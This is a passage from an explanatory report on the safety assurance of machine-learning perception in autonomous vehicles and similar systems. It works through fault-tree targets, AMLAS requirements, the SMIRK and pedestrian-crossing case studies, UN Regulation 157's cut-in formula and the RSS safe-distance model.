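Their simplest demonstration uses points on a square, each with one of two labels, which could represent red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The classifier misclassified 1.8% of ordinary test points. The unweighted average error across the cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the labels, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

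An error rate of 0.49% is almost 10,000 times the maximum allowed for the hypothetical shuttle's detector. The demonstration shows how far a measured error rate can be from its target, though it was not meant to produce a safe classifier.

The margin of error also needs checking. The paper gives a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper confidence limit of 0.004899. With that variance, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.0088. The published limit would be correct if the figure labelled as the variance were the standard deviation. Neither limit would change the comparison with the shuttle much, but someone using the method for certification would need to know which is right.

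Images contain too many pixels for anyone to test every cell, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells. They applied this method to the underwater robot and to a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. They also trained the wheeled robot's classifier on altered images to make it less sensitive to small changes, but its average precision fell from 0.98 to 0.81, which may have made it less reliable overall.

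The method depends on strong assumptions. It treats the data set as representative of real use, although developers often collect equal numbers of rare and common objects for training. For a cell with no labelled data, it takes the classifier's most frequent answer as correct, so it could count a consistent mistake as a success. It also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify in practice.

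### Integrity levels and a ship that avoids collisions

Most safety engineers use the target to choose an integrity level rather than trying to measure how often software fails. IEC 61508 defines four levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The shuttle has two encounters an hour, and its detector is allowed to miss a fraction 5 × 10⁻⁷ of them. This is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one person per million hours, which is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

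Engineers can measure how often relays wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and conventional software repeats a mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so for software the level mainly governs the development process. Following the level 2 process gives good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it does not show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶.

In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) propose extending this approach to ships that use AI. They work for a British engineering consultancy, and Groom formerly led the UK's defence maritime regulator. They would keep IEC 61508's hazard analysis and target-setting method. To build and check the AI, they would add methods from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that is guidance, not a formal standard.

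TR 5469 grades AI in two ways. A *usage level* describes how much control the AI has. At level A1 it can make decisions automatically within a safety-related system, while at A2 it is part of such a system but can't. A *class* describes how well engineers know how to check it:

- **Class 1:** existing safety standards are enough, as with a fixed set of rules.
- **Class 2:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that are.
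- **Class 3:** no known methods can reduce the risk enough. An example is a controller that keeps learning while it operates in an open environment.

Barker and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical ship that avoids collisions without human help. A neural network identifies objects in camera images, and the ship plans a safe course. The ship makes its own decisions, so its AI is at level A1. The network is in Class 2 because it doesn't learn during the voyage and radar provides a second source of information.

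They then work through one desirable property, that developers can specify what the network should do. The requirement is to "correctly identify diverse object types, unpredictable behaviours, and variable weather and sea states". To meet it, developers should define the types of object and weather in the training data, check how well the data cover them, and have independent people check the labels.

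These are sensible instructions, but the requirement is still a general objective. The example doesn't assign the ship an integrity level or a failure rate, and it doesn't specify how many images are enough. Barker and colleagues argue that STPA often lacks a way to turn its findings into verifiable requirements for AI, and that their approach fills this gap. In this example, engineers can use the approach to identify what to specify and check, but they would still have to set a limit, such as how many small boats the network may miss at one nautical mile in rain.

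Their advice on introducing autonomy gradually is easier to apply. A ship would start with human control in limited conditions, and its owners would give it more autonomy as evidence accumulated. If the AI was in Class 3, developers could stop it from learning at sea or have a simpler system check its decisions. This reduces how much developers have to prove about the AI, much as the radar brake does for the shuttle's detector.

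### Where the arithmetic breaks

The shuttle calculation multiplies three numbers, and each can be wrong in a way that component tests won't reveal.

**Dependent failures.** The calculation assumes that the safeguards still work 99 times out of 100 when the detector has missed someone. But the camera and the radar might both have trouble in heavy rain, or with a child behind a parked car. If the safeguards failed in half of the encounters that the detector missed, the rate would be 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This is 50 times the limit for the hazard and five times the limit for the whole shuttle, even though each part would have passed its own test. The developer needs to test the safeguards on the cases that the detector gets wrong, not only on a random sample.

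An average error rate holds only for a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10 million in clear weather and one in 10,000 in fog. If fog accounts for 0.1% of encounters, the average is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, well within the limit. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters one winter, the same detector's average rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice the limit.

People's appearance changes too. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. The JRC expects most of the residual risk to come from rare conditions like these. It warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommends combining the numbers with qualitative arguments.

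The developer may not know the system's true exposure. The figure of two encounters an hour might come from a count during a quiet week. If a new clinic opened beside the route and the number rose to 20, the risk would increase tenfold. The developer also has to decide what counts as an encounter. Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Counting every pedestrian on the pavement would make the detector look better, because most of them are easy to see and never step into the road.

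The developer can deal with some of this by turning its assumptions into requirements. It could require the shuttle to record every time someone steps out in front of it, and the operator to suspend the route if these events average more than two an hour over a month. The limit on fog could work the same way. The EU regulation similarly requires manufacturers that depart from its standard test parameters to support their assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

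## Requirements for learned components

According to the fault tree, the hospital shuttle's pedestrian detector may miss no more than one person in two million. The developers also need requirements for how far away it must recognise people, how accurately it must locate them, and which images to test it on, but nobody can write a full specification for a learned component.

### Why the data stand in for a specification

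A frame of high-definition video contains more than six million numbers, and no engineer can list the combinations that show a pedestrian. Developers mostly use *supervised learning* instead. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as approximating an unknown function. Developers assume that some function *f* gives the correct label for every image. They can't write *f* down, so they collect images that people have labelled, and training adjusts a second function, *h*, until its answers are close to those labels.

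The labelled images therefore partly define what the detector is required to recognise. If they include nobody in a wheelchair, the developers have never specified that a wheelchair user is a pedestrian. The detector may still recognise one, but failing to do so would not violate any written requirement.

Labels are also less stable than written definitions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, describe an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Someone labelling street scenes makes similar decisions, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

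Even with perfect labels, the trained model may differ from *f*. Delseny and colleagues point out that the training images are only a sample of what the system will meet, that the chosen type of model may be unable to represent *f*, and that training may not find the best solution available.

### From system requirement to model requirement

The University of York's companion to SACE, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, covers the step from a component's safety requirement to a trained model. In it, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that developers like to leave requirements implicit in the data, but argue that this works badly for rare events such as accidents. They want concrete requirements that developers can build to and test.

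AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The first stage produces a requirement for the component that would be the same whether engineers programmed or trained it. In the second, the team translates this into requirements for the model. These must include performance requirements, which set measurable limits, such as how often the model may be wrong, and robustness requirements, which cover inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it, such as the same street in worse light.

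For a component that detects people, the guidance gives these examples of each:

- Performance: place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position, and identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- Robustness: perform as required across a defined range of lighting, and identify people whatever their pose.

A fixed limit in pixels allows a larger sideways error in metres when a person is farther away. If a camera's image is 752 pixels wide and covers an angle of 45 degrees, 5 pixels correspond to about 28 centimetres sideways at a distance of 50 metres, and to about 55 centimetres at 100 metres.

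A single accuracy figure is rarely enough, because some mistakes are worse than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, though each counts as one error.

The team then validates the requirements, usually by expert review or simulation. In a simulation, engineers would give a virtual car a detector that only just meets each requirement and check whether the car still behaves safely. This happens before anyone has trained a model.

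Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning in which training ends before the system enters service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

### A pedestrian crossing

The most detailed public example of this translation is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from a requirement on the whole car, which must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives in daylight on British roads, in varying weather, with a camera that takes 30 images a second. From this they derive three performance requirements for the component that detects pedestrians:

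| Requirement | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| At 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on it or close to it | Speed and comfortable braking |
| Miss no pedestrian in more than 1 frame in 5 | Frame rate, limited computing power and the design of the next component |
| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position | A judgement that this leaves enough margin |

"Close" means within one metre, and the car assumes that anyone that close intends to cross.

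Only the 50 metres depends on speed and stopping distance, and the calculation has a gap. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second. In metres and seconds, the speed is 16.7 and the deceleration 5.6, so the braking distance is

16.7² ÷ (2 × 5.6) ≈ 25 metres.

That is half the stated distance. The other 25 metres might allow 1.5 seconds for the software to react. Or the deceleration might be too high, since it is close to the 6 metres per second squared that the EU regulation assumes for a car braking as hard as it can, and few passengers would find that comfortable. A car that slowed by only 10 km/h per second would need exactly 50 metres.

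The two explanations give the same detection distance at 60 km/h but not at other speeds. At 80 km/h, the first would require detection at 78 metres and the second at 89. Gauerhof and colleagues don't say which they intended, so an engineer adapting the requirement to a faster road would have to derive it again.

The frame limit comes from the design of the software. The detector may not have enough computing power to find everyone in every frame, and the component that receives its results ignores changes that last for only one frame. At 60 km/h the car moves 56 centimetres between frames, so missing one frame has little effect, though missing several in a row would have a larger one.

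A detector can meet the 50-centimetre limit on position error and still place a person outside the one-metre zone that counts as "close" to the crossing. If someone about to step out is standing 60 centimetres from the crossing and the detector places them 1.1 metres away, the car treats them as someone who doesn't intend to cross. People already on the crossing aren't affected, because a 50-centimetre error can't put them outside the zone. A simulation with a detector that was always 50 centimetres out would probably expose the problem, and the team could then widen the zone to 1.5 metres.

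The last two requirements concern robustness. The detector must perform as required in every situation the car may meet within its operating domain, and it must cope with defined failures elsewhere in the system, such as a scratched lens.

### Turning the operating domain into data requirements

To meet requirements like these, developers have to specify the data. Both AMLAS and the crossing study ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The operating domain supplies much of the content, and the car's design supplies the rest. Gauerhof and colleagues checked their data requirements against JAAD, a public collection of driving videos that they had used to train a detector:

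| Fact about the car or its domain | What the data must include | What the videos contained |
|---|---|---|
| It drives in the UK | Types of crossing and pedestrian found there | No British locations, pelican crossings, umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| The weather varies | A sufficient range of conditions | Some rain and snow, but no fog |
| It must decide at 50 metres | A sufficient range of distances | Mostly people very close to the car |
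| Its lens will wear | Examples of the effects of failures | None |
| Its camera is above the mirror | Images from a similar position | Images from just below the mirror, which was close enough |

The videos also showed no people with disabilities and no one running. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that the collection was not good enough for this car. Without written data requirements, they might have noticed only that it contained many pedestrians.

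Accuracy mostly concerns labelling. The box a labeller draws around a pedestrian must contain the whole person, because developers measure position errors against it. If the box left out an outstretched arm, the detector's estimate of the person's position could appear to be accurate to within 50 centimetres when it wasn't. The box must also be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits, or the car would treat free road as occupied.

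How labellers resolve disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues report a study in which three eye specialists labelled medical images. Replacing their majority votes with labels they agreed on through adjudication reduced the model's errors by 30%.

Balance means having enough examples of each group that matters. DeepMind reported excellent results for its model for predicting acute kidney failure, but 93.6% of the patients in the data were male. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have set an explicit requirement for gender balance, since hospitals would use the model for women as well.

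The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly when conditions are combined. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a stop-sign detector, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. They require data for every viable combination. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

Paterson and colleagues say that the data for final testing need not be balanced or complete, and should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases. Such data are good for finding weaknesses, but the resulting error rate comes from a deliberately hard test, so engineers shouldn't put it directly into a fault tree as the rate to expect in service.

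All five completeness requirements in the crossing study specify a "sufficient" range of something. The word is as vague here as in a general objective, because a reviewer can see that fog is missing but can't tell how many foggy images would be enough.

### What the 2025 survey found missing

Shahbeigi and Hawkins looked for methods that would help engineers write such requirements. They call their narrative review comprehensive but don't describe how they searched for papers or chose which to include, so a reader can't judge what they missed. They group the literature by problem and list proposed solutions to each, but don't try the methods on a common example. Hawkins helped write both AMLAS and SACE, but he and Shahbeigi are frank about the shortcomings of both.

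In *partial specification*, engineers write down what they can about a concept that nobody can fully define and leave the rest to the data. They might describe a pedestrian as a wireframe figure that moves in certain ways. Another method, *neuro-symbolic AI*, combines a neural network with explicit rules. A structured labelling tool made people's labels more consistent.

One proposal for robustness uses human eyesight as the standard. If a driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the detector should too. Engineers could measure the limit of human recognition in trials with people, but the standard covers only changes to the image and not, say, an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

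The survey found only one framework that offers a reference for judging whether data meets requirements such as "sufficient". The framework collects the concepts and variations that matter in a domain and compares them with the contents of the data set. Developers of a pedestrian detector could use it to discover that their data set contained no wheelchairs, but they would still need to decide how many examples to add.

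The largest gap is in tracing a model's requirements back to the hazards, a problem for which Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical solutions. One group of researchers linked six kinds of system model in a matrix but didn't explain the links. Another proposed replacing the lowest level of written requirements with the training data, the network's structure and its training settings, but gave too little detail to judge whether this would work. Researchers also have no agreed definition of robustness. A high score on a common measure such as *recall*, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, doesn't show that the system is safe. AMLAS and SACE call for clear and sufficient requirements but give no detailed method for writing them or judging whether they suffice.

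Paterson and colleagues, including Hawkins, list similar open questions about AMLAS. They ask how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, to publish a complete safety case for its learned component (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). They followed AMLAS throughout and believed that nobody outside the AMLAS team had applied it so fully before.

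They chose a very small operating domain: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, at speeds of up to 70 km/h. A radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network then decides whether the object is a pedestrian. Once the radar has found such an object, these requirements apply:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres |
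| Missed pedestrians | No more than 7% within 50 metres |
| False alarms | No more than 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Successive frames | In 99% of five-frame sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one frame |
| Position | Within 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second |

The 80-metre distance fits the speed limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. Borg and colleagues took the four-second figure from an earlier braking system and checked it against braking distances.

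Other figures have a weaker basis. The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, where it only illustrates what a requirement looks like. Borg and colleagues tested whether 93% was feasible and checked it again in system tests. The feasibility test shows that a detector can reach 93%, but it doesn't show that this is enough to make a car safe.

The frame limit comes from the crossing study, whose camera took 30 images a second, so five frames lasted a sixth of a second. At SMIRK's 10 images a second, five frames last half a second, so the same fraction allows a gap in detection three times as long. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in half a second.

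A limit of 7% for missed pedestrians would be far too high for the driverless shuttle. It is more reasonable for SMIRK, which only assists a driver who can still brake if it misses someone. The driver can't stop SMIRK from braking suddenly for no reason, though, and a car behind might then hit them. Borg and colleagues therefore set the network's confidence threshold to meet the strict limit on false alarms.

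The team also held a formal inspection of the requirements, in which reviewers from several companies read the document separately and then compared notes. As a result, they added two requirements, one that the detector should recognise pedestrians of any size and another that it should recognise them whatever their appearance.

For the data requirements, Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" with conditions that can be checked. For instance, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at every speed from 0 to 15 km/h. This was easy to do in the simulator, where the team ran eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying speed, angle and distance, for a total of 4,928.

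The team then divided the figures between training and testing. The network trained on two men and a woman, while the child and the construction worker appeared only in the final verification data. This is a demanding test of whether the network can recognise people unlike those it has seen. But the training data did not meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, although the full dataset did.

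Borg and colleagues planned to report the verification results for the whole data set and for eight subgroups, including children, runners, distant pedestrians and people partly outside the picture. As a safeguard, SMIRK checks whether each image resembles its training data, but the team found this check so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

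They concluded more broadly that even this tiny operating domain led to a large safety case. They also warned that simulated examples without pedestrians have limited value. SMIRK's non-pedestrian objects were plain spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, whereas a real road contains dogs, bins and bushes.

### What an average can hide

SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians is an average, so a detector can meet it while missing many children. The verification data contain equal numbers of images of three figures, two adults and one child. A detector that missed 2% of the images of each adult and 17% of the images of the child would miss exactly 7% overall and pass. If children made up only 5% of the images, a detector could miss every child and 2% of the adults and still pass, with an average of 6.9%. Reporting results by subgroup would reveal this, but the numerical requirement doesn't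 set a separate limit for children.

Gauerhof and colleagues found such a difference in the crossing study, using a standard measure that averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. The result was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in the image, 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall and in plain view, and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. People look small in an image mainly because they are far away, and this car has to make its decision at 50 metres. The overall figure, though already poor, therefore understated how often the detector missed the pedestrians it most needed to detect.

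A limit for each subgroup solves this only for subgroups that someone has thought of. Subgroup labels can also be misleading. In the same study, the smallest pedestrians were easier to detect in snow, with a miss rate of 39%, but snow probably didn't help the camera. The snowy videos showed snow lying on the ground, not falling, and nearly all the videos came from one location, so "snow" in these data described a few particular scenes.

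### When errors come together

Errors can also persist across successive frames. If a detector misses a person because of low sun, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later, when the picture has hardly changed.

One aircraft braking aid uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew if they are approaching one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation (one per 5,000 operations), taken from a fault tree for the system.

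The number of images the system examines depends on the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to work from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the system examines 12 images.

Pai requires the system to confirm a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign if 7 or more images fail. If each image fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of missing the sign is

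Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. With *p* = 0.1, this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, comfortably within the limit. The requirement for the neural network is therefore to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which developers can test. Other combinations would also work. If the system needed only 5 detections, each image could fail about 17% of the time, but the risk of false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work, would presumably rise.

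This is the kind of link between hazard and model that Shahbeigi and Hawkins found lacking. But it assumes that successive images are independent, and Pai accepts that they are not. In the worst case, all 12 would fail together, and the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit, even though the network still met its 10% requirement.

In a less extreme but more plausible case, the camera faces low sun in one approach out of 100. The network misses the sign in 90% of images from those approaches and in 9.2% of images from the others. The average is 10%, so the network passes. But the system will miss nearly every sign in low sun, or about one sign in 100 overall, which is 50 times the limit.

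Pai defends assuming independence when setting the requirements, as long as nobody assumes it when checking them. Engineers must test with realistic sequences, and against the original limit as well as the per-image one. This is sound advice, but it leaves the 10% figure as a design target, and meeting it proves little by itself. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers would need about 15,000 representative approaches without a miss. That would take a lot of taxiing, but it is far fewer than the millions of encounters needed for the shuttle.

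SMIRK's requirement for five-frame sequences addresses this problem more directly because it limits how errors cluster. A detector that missed pedestrians in 7% of images, independently from frame to frame, would miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in about 4% of sequences, above the 1% limit. If its misses always came in unbroken runs, the figure would be closer to 7%.

SMIRK's safeguard could undo some of this protection. Once the system rejects an object as unlike its training data, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show. If it wrongly rejected a pedestrian in a single frame, the car wouldn't brake even if all the following frames were perfect.

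### Safe components in an unsafe system

A car can be dangerous even if its detector meets every requirement in the crossing study. The limit of one missed frame in five is safe only because the next component filters out brief changes. If another team replaced that component with one that responded to every frame, the detector would pass the same tests, but the car might release its brakes whenever the detector briefly missed a pedestrian. AMLAS leaves this problem to the wider safety process. Its argument for the learned component rests on the stated assumption that the component already has the right requirements.

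Both pedestrian examples exclude people like those hit in real accidents, although both teams, unlike Uber, wrote these limits down. To keep the scenario simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, but the woman hit by Uber's car in Tempe was crossing elsewhere. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK for upright pedestrians, not for anyone sitting or lying on the road, so its requirements would not have covered the woman whom another car threw in front of the Cruise taxi.

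Installing a model can also reduce its accuracy, because developers may have to store its parameters less precisely to run it on the car's smaller computer. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification tests on the final hardware and want developers to keep monitoring the component in service.

Sometimes a component fails its requirement even though the system does the right thing. SMIRK's tests count a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps enough with the true one. Borg and colleagues show two images in which the network detected the pedestrian but made the box too small or too large, so both detections counted as false alarms even though braking would have been right. They therefore also specified 38 simulated scenarios for the whole system, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with another object, to test whether the car brakes when it should.

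The reverse happened with software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its developers had applied AMLAS, but a new hazard emerged when the software went into use. It could correctly classify a sample as cancerous, and so pass a test of classification alone, but mark too little of the affected tissue on the map it gave the doctor.

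## Writing rules of conduct in a form that can be checked

Requirements for a detector limit how often it may be wrong. Requirements for a whole vehicle also cover its conduct, which regulators often specify only by referring to the law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires such a car to "comply with traffic rules" in the country where it is driving. This single requirement covers that country's whole traffic code.

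Legislators wrote those rules for people, and courts interpret them after the event. To test a car against one of them, someone has to rewrite it as a statement that a computer can evaluate as true or false at every moment of a drive. How well this works depends on the kind of decision.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. One of their case studies is a drone:

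| Layer | What it contains | In the drone | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Fast responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Simulation, testing, proofs about control systems |
| Rules | Explicit rules for normal situations | The "Rules of the Air" that pilots learn | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis, runtime verification, testing |
| Principles | Priorities for situations that the rules don't cover, or in which breaking a rule may be right | "Airmanship" | Mainly model checking of the decision-making program |

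*Model checking* explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If the system can break a rule, the tool produces the steps that lead to the violation. In *theorem proving*, people construct a proof and a computer checks it. *Static analysis* searches code for common bugs without running it. *Runtime verification* monitors the real system as it operates and reports each violation after it occurs, which is too late if a single violation could kill someone.

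Model checking suits the rules layer because the rules are explicit and the choices are distinct, such as whether to turn right or hold course. An autopilot deals with continuous quantities such as wind and speed, so a model simple enough to explore fully tends to be crude. Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers instead demonstrate the autopilot's abilities across a wide range of realistic flights.

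Researchers have formally verified a drone's decision-making software against some of the Rules of the Air. For the principles layer, they have tried ranking outcomes from bad to worse. For example, if a failing drone can stay out of a forbidden but empty zone only by crashing into a populated area, it should warn air traffic control and enter the zone.

The drone's rules are written as separate, readable software, so its designers can check them apart from the rest of the system. If a single neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands, engineers would have no separate rules to inspect and could only check the drone's behaviour.

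The principles layer is the least developed. Fisher and colleagues know of no proposals for testing it, and their examples for a self-driving car are still general objectives, such as "avoid harm to humans where possible". Another is that, if a problem occurs, the car should "safely move to an approved parking area", which is close to what Cruise's taxi attempted while a woman was trapped underneath it.

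Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers look for the rules by starting from how authorities license people for the same job. Developers would go through what applicants are tested on, which laws apply and when a person may justifiably break them. They would also list what examiners take for granted. For example, no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Some tests also need replacing. A written exam shows that a person understands the rules, but software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

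### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

For some situations Regulation 157 goes further than pointing to traffic law and gives a formula. One covers a slower vehicle that moves into the automated car's lane. The car must avoid a collision if

time to collision > *v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is how much faster the automated car is travelling, in metres per second, and 6 is a deceleration in metres per second squared.

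Since the other vehicle keeps its speed, the car only has to lose the difference between their speeds, *v*. At 6 metres per second squared, this takes *v* ÷ 6 seconds. The gap closes at an average of *v* ÷ 2 during that time, so it shrinks by *v*² ÷ 12 metres. At the original closing speed, the gap would shrink by that much in *v* ÷ 12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take effect.

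For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If a car doing 20 metres per second cuts in 12 metres ahead of an automated car doing 30, the automated car must avoid hitting it. If the car cuts in 11 metres ahead, a collision would not break this rule, although the system still must not switch itself off. For a speed difference of 20 metres per second, the threshold gap rises to about 40 metres.

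The regulation also specifies that measurement starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the outside edge of the lane marking, and that the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. Without these details, two inspectors could watch the same manoeuvre and disagree about whether the rule applied.

The EU's rule for fully automated vehicles has the same form as the lane-keeping rule but allows 0.1 seconds less for the delay, so a lane-keeping car has slightly more leeway. The formula's form comes from physics, but people had to agree on its numbers. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, show that the UN working party discussed the formula's terms as an open item after Germany explained the reasons for the cut-in requirements.

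### A careful driver as a computer model

The formula doesn't apply if the other car brakes as it cuts in. The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) required the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" in conditions that the regulation's specific rules didn't cover. An annex to the current version includes two computer models of such a driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable.

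In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed the events and replaced the driver with each model in turn.

| Result | Model with fixed thresholds | Model that brakes in proportion to the threat |
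|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked | 4 | 0 |

The fixed-threshold model does not respond to the other car until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The model then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. A manufacturer relying on this model could classify a crash as unpreventable in a situation where an ordinary driver had avoided one. Olleja and colleagues consider the other model too cautious.

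The sample is small and consists almost entirely of successes, since the researchers selected events in which the driver braked and avoided a crash. A random group of drivers might have done worse. Still, Olleja and colleagues found that neither model behaves much like the driver it is meant to represent, though both give exact, repeatable answers.

### How far behind is far enough?

Regulation 157 sets a minimum following distance at speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car must stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Above that speed, the regulation refers to national law. German law generally requires enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The requirement is therefore a general objective again at the speeds where mistakes are most dangerous.

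Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns this into a number. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They wanted a mathematical version of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The minimum safe distance is

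*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*ₜ² ÷ 2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v*ᵣ: the speed of the rear car
- *v*ₜ: the speed of the car in front
- *ρ*: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*: the least it will brake afterwards
- *B*: the most the car in front will brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming the worst case, where it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

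Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime, and then brakes at 4 or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8. These values are only illustrative. The distance is

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
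| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 78 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 or more | 30 m |
| Car in front can brake at 10 | 66 m |
| Car in front can stop instantly | 97 m |

A manufacturer that assumed slightly better brakes could halve the required following distance without changing the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulation should set the assumed values. They also note that assuming the car ahead can stop instantly would cover every case but make normal traffic impossible.

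RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes unsafe. During its response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A collision can't happen until the gap has become unsafe, and from that moment this response is enough to prevent one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the rear car never hits the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the model.

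The assumptions can fail. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it, so the proof doesn't protect whoever is behind. RSS also guarantees only that a car will not cause a crash, not that it will avoid every crash. A fleet could follow RSS perfectly and still have many crashes caused by other drivers, so its developer would also need a limit on the overall crash rate.

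*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* notes that RSS has no legal basis either, because it doesn't derive from any national traffic code. A developer who has to comply with German law needs to start from the German rule.

### A German traffic rule in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* adds expressions such as "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. *TR2MTL* (2024) explains that the simplest forms can't express how long something lasts. Researchers therefore often use *metric temporal logic*, which can attach a time interval to each expression.

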